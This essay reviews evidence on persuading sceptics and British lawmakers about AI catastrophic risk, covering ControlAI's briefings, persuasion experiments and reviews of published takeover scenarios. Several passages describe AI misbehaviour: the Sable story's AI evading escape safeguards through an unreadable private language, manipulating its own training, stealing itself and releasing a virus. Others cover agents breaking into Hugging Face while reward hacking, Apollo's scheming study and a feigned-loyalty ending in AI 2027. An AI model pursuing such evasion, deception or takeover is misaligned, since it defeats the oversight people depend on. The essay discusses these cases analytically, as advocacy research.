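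Even that question would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, partly because someone's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. She can name evidence that would persuade her, but she has to think it unlikely to turn up, and the median sceptic gave METR's finding a 1% chance.

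The Hugging Face incident of 2026 comes closer than any essay to what these sceptics asked for, but it probably wouldn't meet the test because the agents didn't avoid shutdown.

The sceptics gave almost no weight to other people changing their minds, at least when those people were on the other side. Seven of nine said their estimates wouldn't change if leading AI safety researchers halved their own. Expert opinion also did badly in the AI Impacts polls and with conservatives in the Engagious tests, so it is a weak argument to use with doubters.

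In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had new results from their joint studies, while the forecasters mostly had only arguments, because the events they had agreed to watch for were still years away.

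### What AI experts object to

If people who build AI were sceptical only because they hadn't heard the arguments, they might be easier to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Each rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage and rated the statements again.

Before the reading, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 42% that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to worry about. Fewer thought that future AIs will be tools without their own goals (37%) or that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (35%). But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 20% must have held this view while also thinking the risks are overstated. An expert who calls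 the warnings exaggerated may therefore still support work on the problem.

Many of the experts didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

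The survey doesn't show that learning the terms makes people worry about AI. People who worry about AI have more reason to learn the terms, and the sample included some AI safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried. The superforecasters stayed sceptical even after learning the arguments well enough to restate them.

Field tested persuasion more directly by randomly assigning people to read one of four texts: an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy about several technologies, a dramatic scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed people's answers significantly, and the scenario did no better than the news article. Readers found Russell's argument the most convincing. They complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events"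 and of trends extended from a graph as if they had to continue.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal. A survey that small would miss all but a large effect. Its results don't support the idea that a vivid scenario persuades technical experts, but they can't rule out a modest benefit.

### Newcomers and informed doubters

The results suggest that people new to the subject change their views and that informed doubters hardly do. Comparing the studies directly is risky, because one measured worry on a ten-point scale, another used wide ranges of probability and a third asked for exact figures. All the sceptical forecasters would have fallen into Harvard's lowest range, "under 5%", before and after, and the median sceptic's estimate could have risen tenfold and stayed in that range. Comparisons within a single study avoid this problem.

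The Harvard survey supports the pattern, subject to its weaknesses. Alexander thought his own data did not, because people with only a little familiarity rose by 0.8 points, which he considered not very different from the overall average of 0.5. But that average includes those people, who made up 38% of the participants. If both figures describe the same sample, the others rose by only about 0.3. This estimate is rough because the numbers are rounded, and Alexander reported no test of the difference, but the difference is in the same direction as in the Harvard results.

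The AI Impacts polls fit less well. Most members of the public probably knew little about the arguments, yet their estimates rose by only about one point. Poll respondents read a few lines on a screen, while the Harvard audience spent an evening at the event and Alexander's readers read a full essay. Newcomers may need that much time, and they may also need to be interested already, as people who chose to attend the event were.

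Rosenberg and colleagues chose their sceptics partly for having kept very low estimates throughout the earlier tournament. People who have already resisted one round of arguments will probably resist another, so the result is weak evidence of how a scientist or senator who has thought only briefly about AI risk would respond.

Being informed is also different from being doubtful. The Harvard experts weren't doubters, since their estimates before the talk were similar to everyone else's. They may have kept those estimates because they already knew the arguments, which would apply equally to a well-read believer. In that survey, how much people already knew predicted who would change their estimates, while their first estimates did not.

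This evidence leaves out the people advocates most often have in mind, who have heard little about AI risk and think it sounds absurd. The newcomers who changed their minds at Harvard came from an audience whose median estimate of the risk was already 50%, and the sceptics who didn't change their minds knew the arguments thoroughly. A useful trial would recruit people who know little about the risk and put it below 1%, give them a full essay with either an exotic example or a familiar weakness, and then show half of them the best objections.

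## Persuading lawmakers

Many lawmakers have heard little about AI risk. Unlike a voter, who can simply believe a convincing warning, a lawmaker may also have to defend it to colleagues, journalists and constituents, and then find something to do about it. The fullest account of trying to persuade lawmakers comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that has briefed well over a hundred members of Britain's legislatures. It has collected far more signatures than insiders expected, though its record doesn't show which part of the message worked.

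### Little time, and a reputation to protect

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes ControlAI's early meetings with lawmakers. As a policy adviser at ControlAI, García Martínez briefed over 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. They came in roughly equal numbers from the House of Commons, the House of Lords, and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

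She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for small tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. Hardly anyone in these offices can spend a day reading about AI. Several MPs and staff told her that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI.

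Some offices in the US Congress also know very little about AI. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes a campaigner who writes as Mass_Driver and who, in December 2024, met at least five congressional offices that didn't know AI developers fell outside existing whistleblower laws. A few months later, the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is. These are one campaigner's anecdotes, but companies are clearly better placed to inform these offices. Mass_Driver counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though many presumably lobbied on other subjects too. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that the participants in a Senate subcommittee's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology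 industry.

Lawmakers also have to repeat the case in their own words. An MP can't justify supporting a campaign by saying that some nice people made a good pitch. García Martínez therefore advises against dense or technical arguments, which may persuade someone in a meeting but are soon forgotten. This counts against Karnofsky's essay as well as Yudkowsky's story, because an MP might follow all six of Karnofsky's steps in conversation and still be unable to repeat them in an interview.

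Sounding odd hurts lawmakers politically, especially the first to speak out. ControlAI found its first ten or so supporters the hardest to win, because they could not point to colleagues who had already joined. Once it had 40 or 50, supporters began introducing it to other members, and meetings became easier to get.

Finally, lawmakers want to know what they can do. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" An MP who hears that the buses are unreliable knows whom to write to, but no single MP can steer the development of AI. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps much earlier in the conversation.

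### A ControlAI briefing, step by step

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes and usually involves two people from ControlAI. García Martínez gives talking points rather than a fixed script, but her advice implies an order.

The adviser opens with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories. García Martínez contrasts this with announcing that AI poses an extinction risk, which invites the reply "How so?" and leaves an unknown campaigner to prove the claim. The parliamentarian reads down the list, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates is on it. Some parliamentarians are surprised that the people building the technology signed. García Martínez says she was also surprised and asked herself what was driving their concern.

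She then explains how developers make AI, which she sums up as "AI is grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line and broadly understand how it works. Developers of modern AI instead feed large amounts of data to a neural network, which learns patterns from it, and they can tell little by inspecting the result. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to. Her explanation addresses the belief that AI does only what people tell it to.

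García Martínez then gives the parliamentarian a documented case of bad behaviour, a 2024 study of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues a goal while hiding this from the people in charge of it. Apollo Research, which ran the study, explains the main results in a video of under two minutes. García Martínez advises against mentioning scheming before the listener knows how AI systems work, because some people assume that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme.

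She also compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its maximum load, drug companies must test a medicine in stages, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. If AI is comparably dangerous, its developers should have to meet comparable standards. An opponent has to reject the comparison or argue that the existing standards are too strict. García Martínez warns that the conversation can drift into bridges and medicines. A harder problem is that loss of control has no agreed measure equivalent to the load a bridge must bear.

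The briefing ends with a clear request to publicly support ControlAI's campaign statement. To show that voters care, the adviser can bring press cuttings and polls. Parliamentarians often ask to keep the cuttings. In one poll that YouGov conducted with ControlAI, 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

This method makes little use of scenarios. García Martínez thinks that talk of an AI escaping or of superintelligence can seem abrupt when the listener lacks the background. She quotes Yudkowsky on explainers who go back one step when they need to go back two or more. ControlAI begins with the alarming claim about extinction but leaves out the story of how it would happen.

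An AI that deceives its testers is still a long way from defeating humanity, and the argument relies on the signatories' authority to fill that gap. A parliamentarian who asks how deception could lead to defeat will need something like Karnofsky's argument. Those who don't ask may leave convinced that AI needs rules, but unable to explain why anyone mentions extinction.

### What the signatures show

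By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported its campaign. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone, and over 100 parliamentarians had signed. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the number of signatories at more than 125 on 30 July 2026.

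When ControlAI first showed its statement to some staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, but this doesn't show that the word helped. ControlAI had no version without it to compare, and a milder text might have attracted more signatures.

The statement's wording also makes it easier to sign than it sounds. "Extinction" appears only in a sentence reporting what Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said. A signatory can defend that sentence by pointing to the 2023 statement, however likely she thinks extinction is. The signatories themselves claim that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", praise specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

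Appeals to authority seem to work on lawmakers, although they did badly in the AI Impacts polls and the Engagious dial tests. The reason may be that participants in those studies only had to decide what they believed, while a lawmaker also has to decide what she can risk saying. Quoting Geoffrey Hinton is safer for her than making her own prediction. ControlAI hasn't tested this explanation.

The most detailed assessment of the campaign, published on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, is not independent. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. They declare this conflict of interest. They report 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

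The rise from one in three to nearly one in two could mean that the pitch improved, or that lawmakers became easier to persuade once colleagues had signed. The figures also suggest that many signed without hearing the pitch. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings produced a signature, that accounts for 78 signatories and leaves about 47 who signed by some other route, such as by email. On this rough estimate, something other than the briefing may account for over a third of the total. lgonza credits emails from members of the public with only five to ten signatures.

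Signatures seem to have slowed, although García Martínez writes that the message is spreading "faster and faster", which may be true of speeches and debates. ControlAI apparently passed 100 signatures in December 2025, about a year after it began briefing lawmakers systematically. It added at most 25 in the next five months, and Ahmed's figure for late July was still "more than 125".

lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and place it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. That depends on counting members of the Lords and the devolved legislatures. If only MPs count, their figures give a different picture:

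| Campaign | What MPs backed | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | regulation of powerful AI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | a climate and nature bill | 192 | about 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | a referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 12 months | about 87 |
| The Big Ask | a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

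ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, no contacts there at the start and a subject few members had heard of. The other three campaigns began with a familiar issue, and the Big Ask needed only a signature on a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to little. Keeping pace with Zero Hour is therefore an achievement, but not an exceptional one. The figure of 16 months may also be too low, because García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which would make it 20 months.

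The parliamentarians ControlAI met were probably easier to persuade than those it didn't. Britain has about 1,400 parliamentarians, so 160 meetings reached at most one in nine. García Martínez first looked for members with an interest in AI and later wrote to others without an introduction, but everyone she met had agreed to spend 45 minutes on the subject. Fear of voters doesn't seem to have deterred many MPs from signing. MPs received 42% of the introductory briefings and made up about 37% of the signatories, even though they face elections and members of the Lords don't.

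ControlAI could learn more from the meetings it already holds by choosing at random whether to open with the 2023 statement, a familiar weakness such as insecure hospital computers, or a scenario. Even with 160 meetings split evenly between two openings, and about half the lawmakers signing, the trial would probably miss any difference smaller than 20 percentage points. An adviser would also find it hard to put equal effort into an opening she thinks is worse.

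Signatures don't change the law by themselves, but the campaign has led to some parliamentary action. The Lords have held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza and the co-author wrote.

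Supporters may also want different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean recognising superintelligence as a security threat and investing heavily in British AI. ControlAI now argues for a ban on superintelligence, but its statement calls only for binding regulation. An MP who signed the statement hasn't agreed to a ban, and ControlAI could lose her trust by counting her as a supporter of one.

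It is too early to say whether the method works in the United States. According to lgonza, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices in about nine months. In Britain, nine out of ten introductory briefings were with parliamentarians themselves. In Congress, aides will more often have to relay the argument, so keeping it short and memorable matters even more.

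### Warnings as advertising

Opening with a list that includes the heads of AI companies invites the objection that their warnings are a marketing ploy. García Martínez hears this objection from parliamentarians and calls it fair. She replies that scientists such as Bengio and Hinton give the same warning, and that Hinton left Google to speak freely. She adds that current and former employees agree, and that some were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares.

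In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, raises a version of the objection that this reply doesn't fully answer. He accepts that the warnings may be sincere and the risks real. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio thinks it helps to sell AI anyway, "intentional or not". OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and an investor may conclude that a technology able to end civilisation can also handle office work.

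García Martínez's reply is about motives rather than the effects Serazio describes. Someone who gives up a fortune to warn people is probably sincere, but his warning may still raise the company's value. Campaigners therefore have a reason to think about how they describe AI, but lawmakers can't infer from this that the danger is unreal, because a true warning can also promote the company.

A lawmaker doesn't need to know why the executives signed. If she suspects them of exaggerating, outside tests would give her better evidence than their word, and a worried lawmaker would want the same tests. ControlAI could make this suspicion less likely by starting with the scientists on the list and mentioning the executives later. That would lose some of the surprise that García Martínez finds so useful, but it would rely less on people whom most Americans distrust.

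### Stories and data in experiments

ControlAI's record can't separate the effect of a message from the effects of persistence and personal contact, but experiments can, and one was about AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random, which told a story, gave expert information or, as a control, described only the think tank. Each message emphasised either technological competition or ethics.

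Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the control version, and expert information raised it by 28%. These figures are relative increases, not the share of offices that responded. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories and expert information were equally effective. Emphasising ethics also worked as well as emphasising competition.

Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The stories concerned subjects such as competition with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The experiment shows that a familiar, real story can get a legislator's attention as well as a fact sheet can. It doesn't show that the story changes the legislator's mind, or that a story about an AI takeover would get as much attention.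 The emails went out in late 2021, before most legislators had used a chatbot. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, so some of the effect may have faded as more states passed laws.

A smaller Canadian trial suggests the opposite. In *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, Bochon, Dean and colleagues (2023) invited 263 policymakers in the Northwest Territories to a ten-minute online briefing. Half of the invitations included the stories of two women affected by government policies. Four of the 133 people who received the stories attended, compared with 10 of the 130 who didn't (p = 0.09). Fourteen people in each group had accepted the invitation. The difference could easily be chance, since it would have disappeared if three people in each group had acted differently. People who hadn't replied cited travel, changed priorities and the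 hunting season when the organisers telephoned them.

Stories do no better when lawmakers judge a document already in front of them. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024) gave each of 331 American local officials one of four briefs on how planning rules affect obesity: one in the usual format, one that told a story, one that presented the risks in simple figures and pictures, and one that combined the story with the figures. Officials rated no version significantly higher than the others. Only about 4% of those invited finished the survey, so the result may not apply to busier or less interested officials.

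Local evidence seemed to matter more than format. When Dodson and colleagues asked the officials what determines which issues they work on, 92% called data on their own area important, and the same share named constituents' needs or opinions. Those who valued local data had about seven times the odds of saying they would use the brief, though this estimate is very imprecise (95% interval about 2 to 53).

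In 2011 Brownson and colleagues emailed state legislators, legislative staff and senior officials one of four briefs on breast cancer screening. Each brief centred on either data or a story, and used either state or local figures. The researchers asked how clear and credible people found the briefs, so the trial can't show how anyone would vote. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* (Petkovic, Welch and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six trials, including this one, of ways to summarise research for decision-makers. Two of the trials measured whether people used the evidence, and four measured knowledge, understanding or beliefs. The summaries made little or no difference to any of these.

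Drawing on a study of state legislators who gave priority to cancer, Brownson later advised advocates to tell a compelling story and have someone the legislator respects deliver it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Legislators who prioritize fighting cancer more likely to base decisions on research*. ControlAI's experience fits the advice about the messenger better than the advice about the story, because colleagues who had signed could make the introductions themselves.

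The finding about local data may be the most useful one for an advocate choosing between kinds of example. She can apply a vulnerability argument to the hospital or power company in a lawmaker's district and tell him what would stop working if an AI broke in. Nobody can give local figures for molecular machines. The advantage of familiar examples is an inference from studies of obesity and cancer screening, none of which compared familiar examples with exotic ones.

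### Showing lawmakers what AI can do

Some lawmakers doubt the danger because the AI they have used doesn't impress them. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez often jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a better sense of what is coming than any polished pitch. Parliamentarians who have asked a chatbot to write a speech in their style are often surprised by the result, though she doubts this shows them how powerful AI could become.

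These examples demonstrate ability, which is only part of the case. A demonstration of misuse could have an AI write a convincing email in the lawmaker's name asking her staff to pay an invoice. That would show her a familiar weakness in her own office, but she would learn what a criminal can do with AI, not why an AI might act against the people in charge of it. The Apollo Research video that ControlAI recommends comes closer to explaining why, because it is about models that schemed.

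The video's value depends on how the adviser introduces it. The paper's title claims only that leading models are "capable of" scheming, and the researchers built artificial situations to find out whether they would. The Times ran the story under a headline about ChatGPT trying to stop its own shutdown. A colleague who has read the paper could embarrass a parliamentarian who repeats that headline in a debate. García Martínez also presents the video with the rest of the briefing, so the video's own effect is unknown. ControlAI could measure it by showing the video in a random half of its meetings.

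A real incident gives lawmakers something they can act on without endorsing any prediction. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked:

- what the government thinks the incident means for Britain's approach to AI safety;
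- which rules require anyone to report such incidents, and whether they are adequate;
- what it has discussed with developers about AI systems that bypass safety controls, and how confident it is in their testing before release;
- whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still enough, or whether it is considering new legal requirements.

Onwurah described the incident in one sentence and asked a named minister for answers, which she intended to publish, by 18 September. She made her case without mentioning extinction or superintelligence, so any member of the committee could defend her questions to a constituent who thinks AI takeover is nonsense. Such questions are also one answer for the parliamentarian who wanted to know what he could do, since members can put them to ministers without waiting for a new law.

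The letter also shows how quickly a real incident becomes one item among several. Onwurah used the rest of it to ask about a possible conflict of interest at ARIA, a public research funder whose chair had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic. Her questions about the incident concern reporting, testing and company promises, all of which could improve without anyone deciding whether superintelligence is too dangerous to build. An advocate of a ban would still have to argue that it is.

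In the United States, members of both parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act by the end of July, according to Ahmed. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack only the week before, so the timing alone can't show whether the incident prompted the bill.

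## How published catastrophe scenarios were received

Two detailed stories of an AI takeover came out in 2025 and reached readers well beyond those already worried about one. One is part of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The other, *AI 2027*, is a free online scenario that follows the next few years month by month. The evidence on how people received them comes mostly from reviewers, who are a poor sample of the public but do explain what put them off.

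### The story of Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on an AI called Sable. Before that, they argue that a superintelligence would have its own goals and could defeat people. Afterwards, they explain why they think current safety work will fail and why they want a worldwide ban.

In the story, a company called Galvanic trains Sable with a new method that makes it cleverer the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. Galvanic's safeguards against escape worked on older models, but Sable's thoughts drift into a private language that doesn't trigger the safeguards. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so it shapes them to make the version sold to customers want to escape too.

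After the release, copies of Sable find one another, steal the full system and rent computers with stolen cryptocurrency. They recruit human helpers, some of whom believe Sable is their boyfriend, and quietly sabotage rival companies. Sable then releases a virus that feels like a light cold and causes, on average, twelve kinds of cancer a month later. It could design a disease that kills everyone, but it still needs people to keep the power on. People hand over more and more computers so that Sable can look for cures, and they let AI do the work of the sick. Sable waits to make itself superintelligent until it has enough computers to work out how to ensure that a cleverer version would share its goals. After that it no longer needs people, because it can rely on robots and automated factories or invent nanotechnology, whichever comes first. People die because Sable kills them or because its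 industry overheats the planet.

Most of the Sable scenario is closer to the vulnerability argument than to the molecular machines of *AGI Ruin*. Sable wins by hacking, theft, deception and disease, and any nanotechnology arrives after people have lost. The virus also avoids Yudkowsky's old objection to a plain pandemic, because it makes people dependent on the AI and keeps most of them working.

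Sable tries many ways of getting money, computers and human help at once, and only some of them have to work. A reader who finds a way to block one hasn't stopped it. The extra routes do little, though, to persuade someone who doubts that Sable would want to escape at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares say plainly that the story is only an example. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to one of the reviews, quotes their remark that "there are many different ways the future could go". They add that all of these ways lead to the same place if such a story is allowed to begin. The caveat is sensible, but one example can't support the strong claim that follows it, which has to rest on the argument in the other chapters.

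### What reviewers made of it

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* gave the story its warmest review, recommending the book to readers who doubt that a superintelligence could defeat people. The reviewer had never doubted it, and preferred an example from family life. A five-year-old who has taken the superglue is astonished that her mother knows, because she doesn't realise that the glue on her hands gives her away. People trying to outwit a superintelligence would be in the child's position. The example repeats the general capability argument in a form that most parents will recognise, with no plot to criticise.

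The same reviewer thought most intelligent disagreement is about whether AI will have long-term goals at all. Many people imagine companies building a much better ChatGPT that only answers questions, but the story of Sable starts with an AI that already has long-term goals.

Other reviewers found the story a distraction. Scott Alexander, who ran the 2016 essay experiment, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that it sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He thought that any story about superintelligence will sound like science fiction, but that a good one makes everything seem eerily normal given the technology. He thought each twist, from the secret copy to the AI boyfriends, gives readers another chance to decide that the whole thing is crazy. He also objected to the new training method, which lets one AI become dangerous all at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect but more moderate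 researchers don't. He argued that Yudkowsky and Soares should defend such a method if they think it is likely, and that otherwise including it unfairly favours their view.

Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, which he offers as the better kind of story, so he isn't a neutral judge. He still called the book impressive and was comfortable recommending it to ordinary readers.

Collier made a similar complaint in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*. She found parts of the story plausible but thought it depended on a very fast jump from subhuman to superhuman AI, which the book hardly defends. *Contra Collier on IABIED* answers that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose an AI that can't improve itself much until people have lost control. That is true of the middle of the story. But Sable gets its first big advantage from the new training method, so the plot does include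 a sudden jump, though Sable doesn't cause it by redesigning itself.

Collier also picked out the book's "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond", calling them a Yudkowsky classic. Nothing important in the plot depends on them, but readers who know his earlier work evidently still notice them. An exotic detail can therefore hurt an advocate's case even when the scenario would work without it.

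Part of the problem was the writing. Transformer's *Book Review* complained of tortured sentences and "fantasy-novel flourishes" that don't project competence, which matters when the writers go on to ask for treaties backed by air strikes. The reviewer liked one short passage that compares people facing a superintelligence to the Aztecs facing guns, without trying to predict what method it would use. But Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, found the book easy to read and enjoyable.

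The most useful review for a lawmaker is probably Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), published by the legal and security site Lawfare. Kraus found the story of Sable engaging and read it as a list of places to put defences. If researchers stopped when an AI began to think in a language they couldn't read, Sable would struggle to hide. Better security at the company could keep it from stealing a copy of itself, and better security at laboratories could keep it from starting a plague. As with the smart meters, a reader who has thought of ways to block Sable's route may feel safe too soon, but the story is still useful if it leads a sceptic to ask for all these defences.

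Kraus also noticed that nobody in the story reacts much. Galvanic does no real safety testing, no government has passed meaningful rules, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. The Hugging Face incident partly supports this objection, because OpenAI publicly identified its own agents as the attackers within weeks. But those agents weren't trying to stay hidden for years, and OpenAI had records of what they did.

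These reviews give little evidence of how sceptics would respond. Alexander, Collier and the reviewers for The Argument and Transformer all take the danger seriously, and their objections are largely about how to make the case. A reviewer for The Spectator was much more hostile and dismissed the book as partly "third-rate sci-fi". The Harvard survey measured responses to a talk and discussion with Soares, so it can't show how the story of Sable affected its readers.

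### A retelling with fewer inventions

AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video that also covers the book's main arguments. The channel published a list of its changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and explained that it made nearly all of them to simplify the story (for example, by leaving out the repeated waves of the pandemic) or to make Sable more like the AI systems people already use.

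| | Sable in the book | Sable in the video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How it thinks | in long strings of numbers that people can't read | in words, as current chatbots do |
| How it runs | as one mind spread over 200,000 chips | as many separate copies |
| How it changes itself | by planting thoughts in its answers for Galvanic's training to reinforce | by retraining itself directly |

In the book, Sable does sixteen hours of thinking that would take a person about 14,000 years, even if each string of numbers held no more meaning than one English word. The video uses a less extreme figure. AI in Context wanted viewers to see that a dangerous situation might require only stronger versions of existing technology, without any breakthrough. It says the changes are not a criticism of the book's realism.

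The retelling therefore drops the invention that Alexander disliked most, and the plot still works. But an AI that thinks in words is easier to supervise, and a viewer may ask why nobody at Galvanic read its thoughts. The *AI 2027* team faced the same problem. It conceded that AIs which still reasoned mostly in readable English would be much easier to catch, and that its story would then be more optimistic. S.K. quotes this passage in a line-by-line defence of Yudkowsky and Soares. Making a scenario more familiar can make one of its steps less convincing, and the storyteller then has to supply another explanation, such as an AI that writes harmless-looking thoughts or a company too rushed to check them.

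AI in Context gives no figures for how viewers responded. Its two versions of Sable would make a good experiment, though, because they share a plot and differ mainly in how strange the AI is. Researchers could film both, show each to a random half of a sceptical audience, and then ask how likely a loss of control seemed. Comparing the book's readers with the video's viewers wouldn't work, because people who buy the book probably differ from people who click on a video.

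### The charge that such stories can't be tested

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) was the harshest criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have an obvious interest in the matter. They open by saying that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and a long fictional story where readers should expect evidence.

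Barnett and his co-founders argue that a theory about AI's motives should make testable predictions about current AI systems. Millions of people use chatbots every day, and hardly anyone catches one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that a friendly chatbot proves little, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-founders compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. That is possible, but the suspicion is silly without a specific reason for it. If both good and bad behaviour fit the theory, they say, no observation could count against it.

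S.K. replies that the criticism misunderstands the purpose of the chapters about Sable, which only illustrate how an AI could win. Other chapters give the reasons for expecting it to want to win. S.K. grants that Yudkowsky's fondness for metaphor makes his arguments look weaker than they are. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a more sympathetic response to Mechanize, accepts that the arguments are unfalsifiable and have little evidence behind them, but points out that this doesn't make them wrong. How persuasive a reader should find them then depends on how much the reader trusts theory when there is little data.

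Other defenders say that falsifiability depends on the rival theory. Suppose one person expects AI to become much more capable and then turn on people, and another expects it to become much more capable and stay under control. Both expect today's chatbots to be mostly polite, so polite chatbots can't settle their argument. The two theories are equally hard to test until AI is far more capable.

This is a fair reply to someone who treats polite chatbots as proof of safety, but it doesn't justify near-certainty of disaster. An astronomer who announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually say where it will be next month. People who claim to understand AI well enough to be sure of the outcome should similarly be able to make some unusual prediction about what will happen before then. A commenter on *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* made a milder version of this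 point about Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The commenter rejected the charge that the book couldn't be tested, but agreed that it would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

Barnett and colleagues themselves named cheating on tests, known as reward hacking, as one of the more plausible sources of future risk, because AI systems already did it. Less than a year later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. The incident shows that this more modest kind of risk can include a serious attack. But the fault was a familiar one that engineers can now work to fix, and the incident doesn't show whether later systems would escape correction.

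### Why *AI 2027* has dates

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that builds a series of AI agents. OpenBrain trains the third agent to do research on its own, and nobody notices that its goals have drifted because nobody can read its reasoning. The fourth agent works against its makers. When they find signs of this, the company's leaders must decide whether to slow down, and the scenario splits into two endings. In one, they don't slow down, and the AI pretends to be loyal until it is ready to get rid of people. In the other, they shut the agent down and regain control, though the AI Futures Project admits that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions.

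The group said it wrote in such detail because working through a whole story made it notice questions it would otherwise have missed, and because concrete predictions would let people check later who had been right. The second reason answers the charge of unfalsifiability. Nobody can prove the Sable story wrong, since it has no dates and is only an example, but anyone can check a scenario that predicts what AI will score on a coding test by the middle of 2025.

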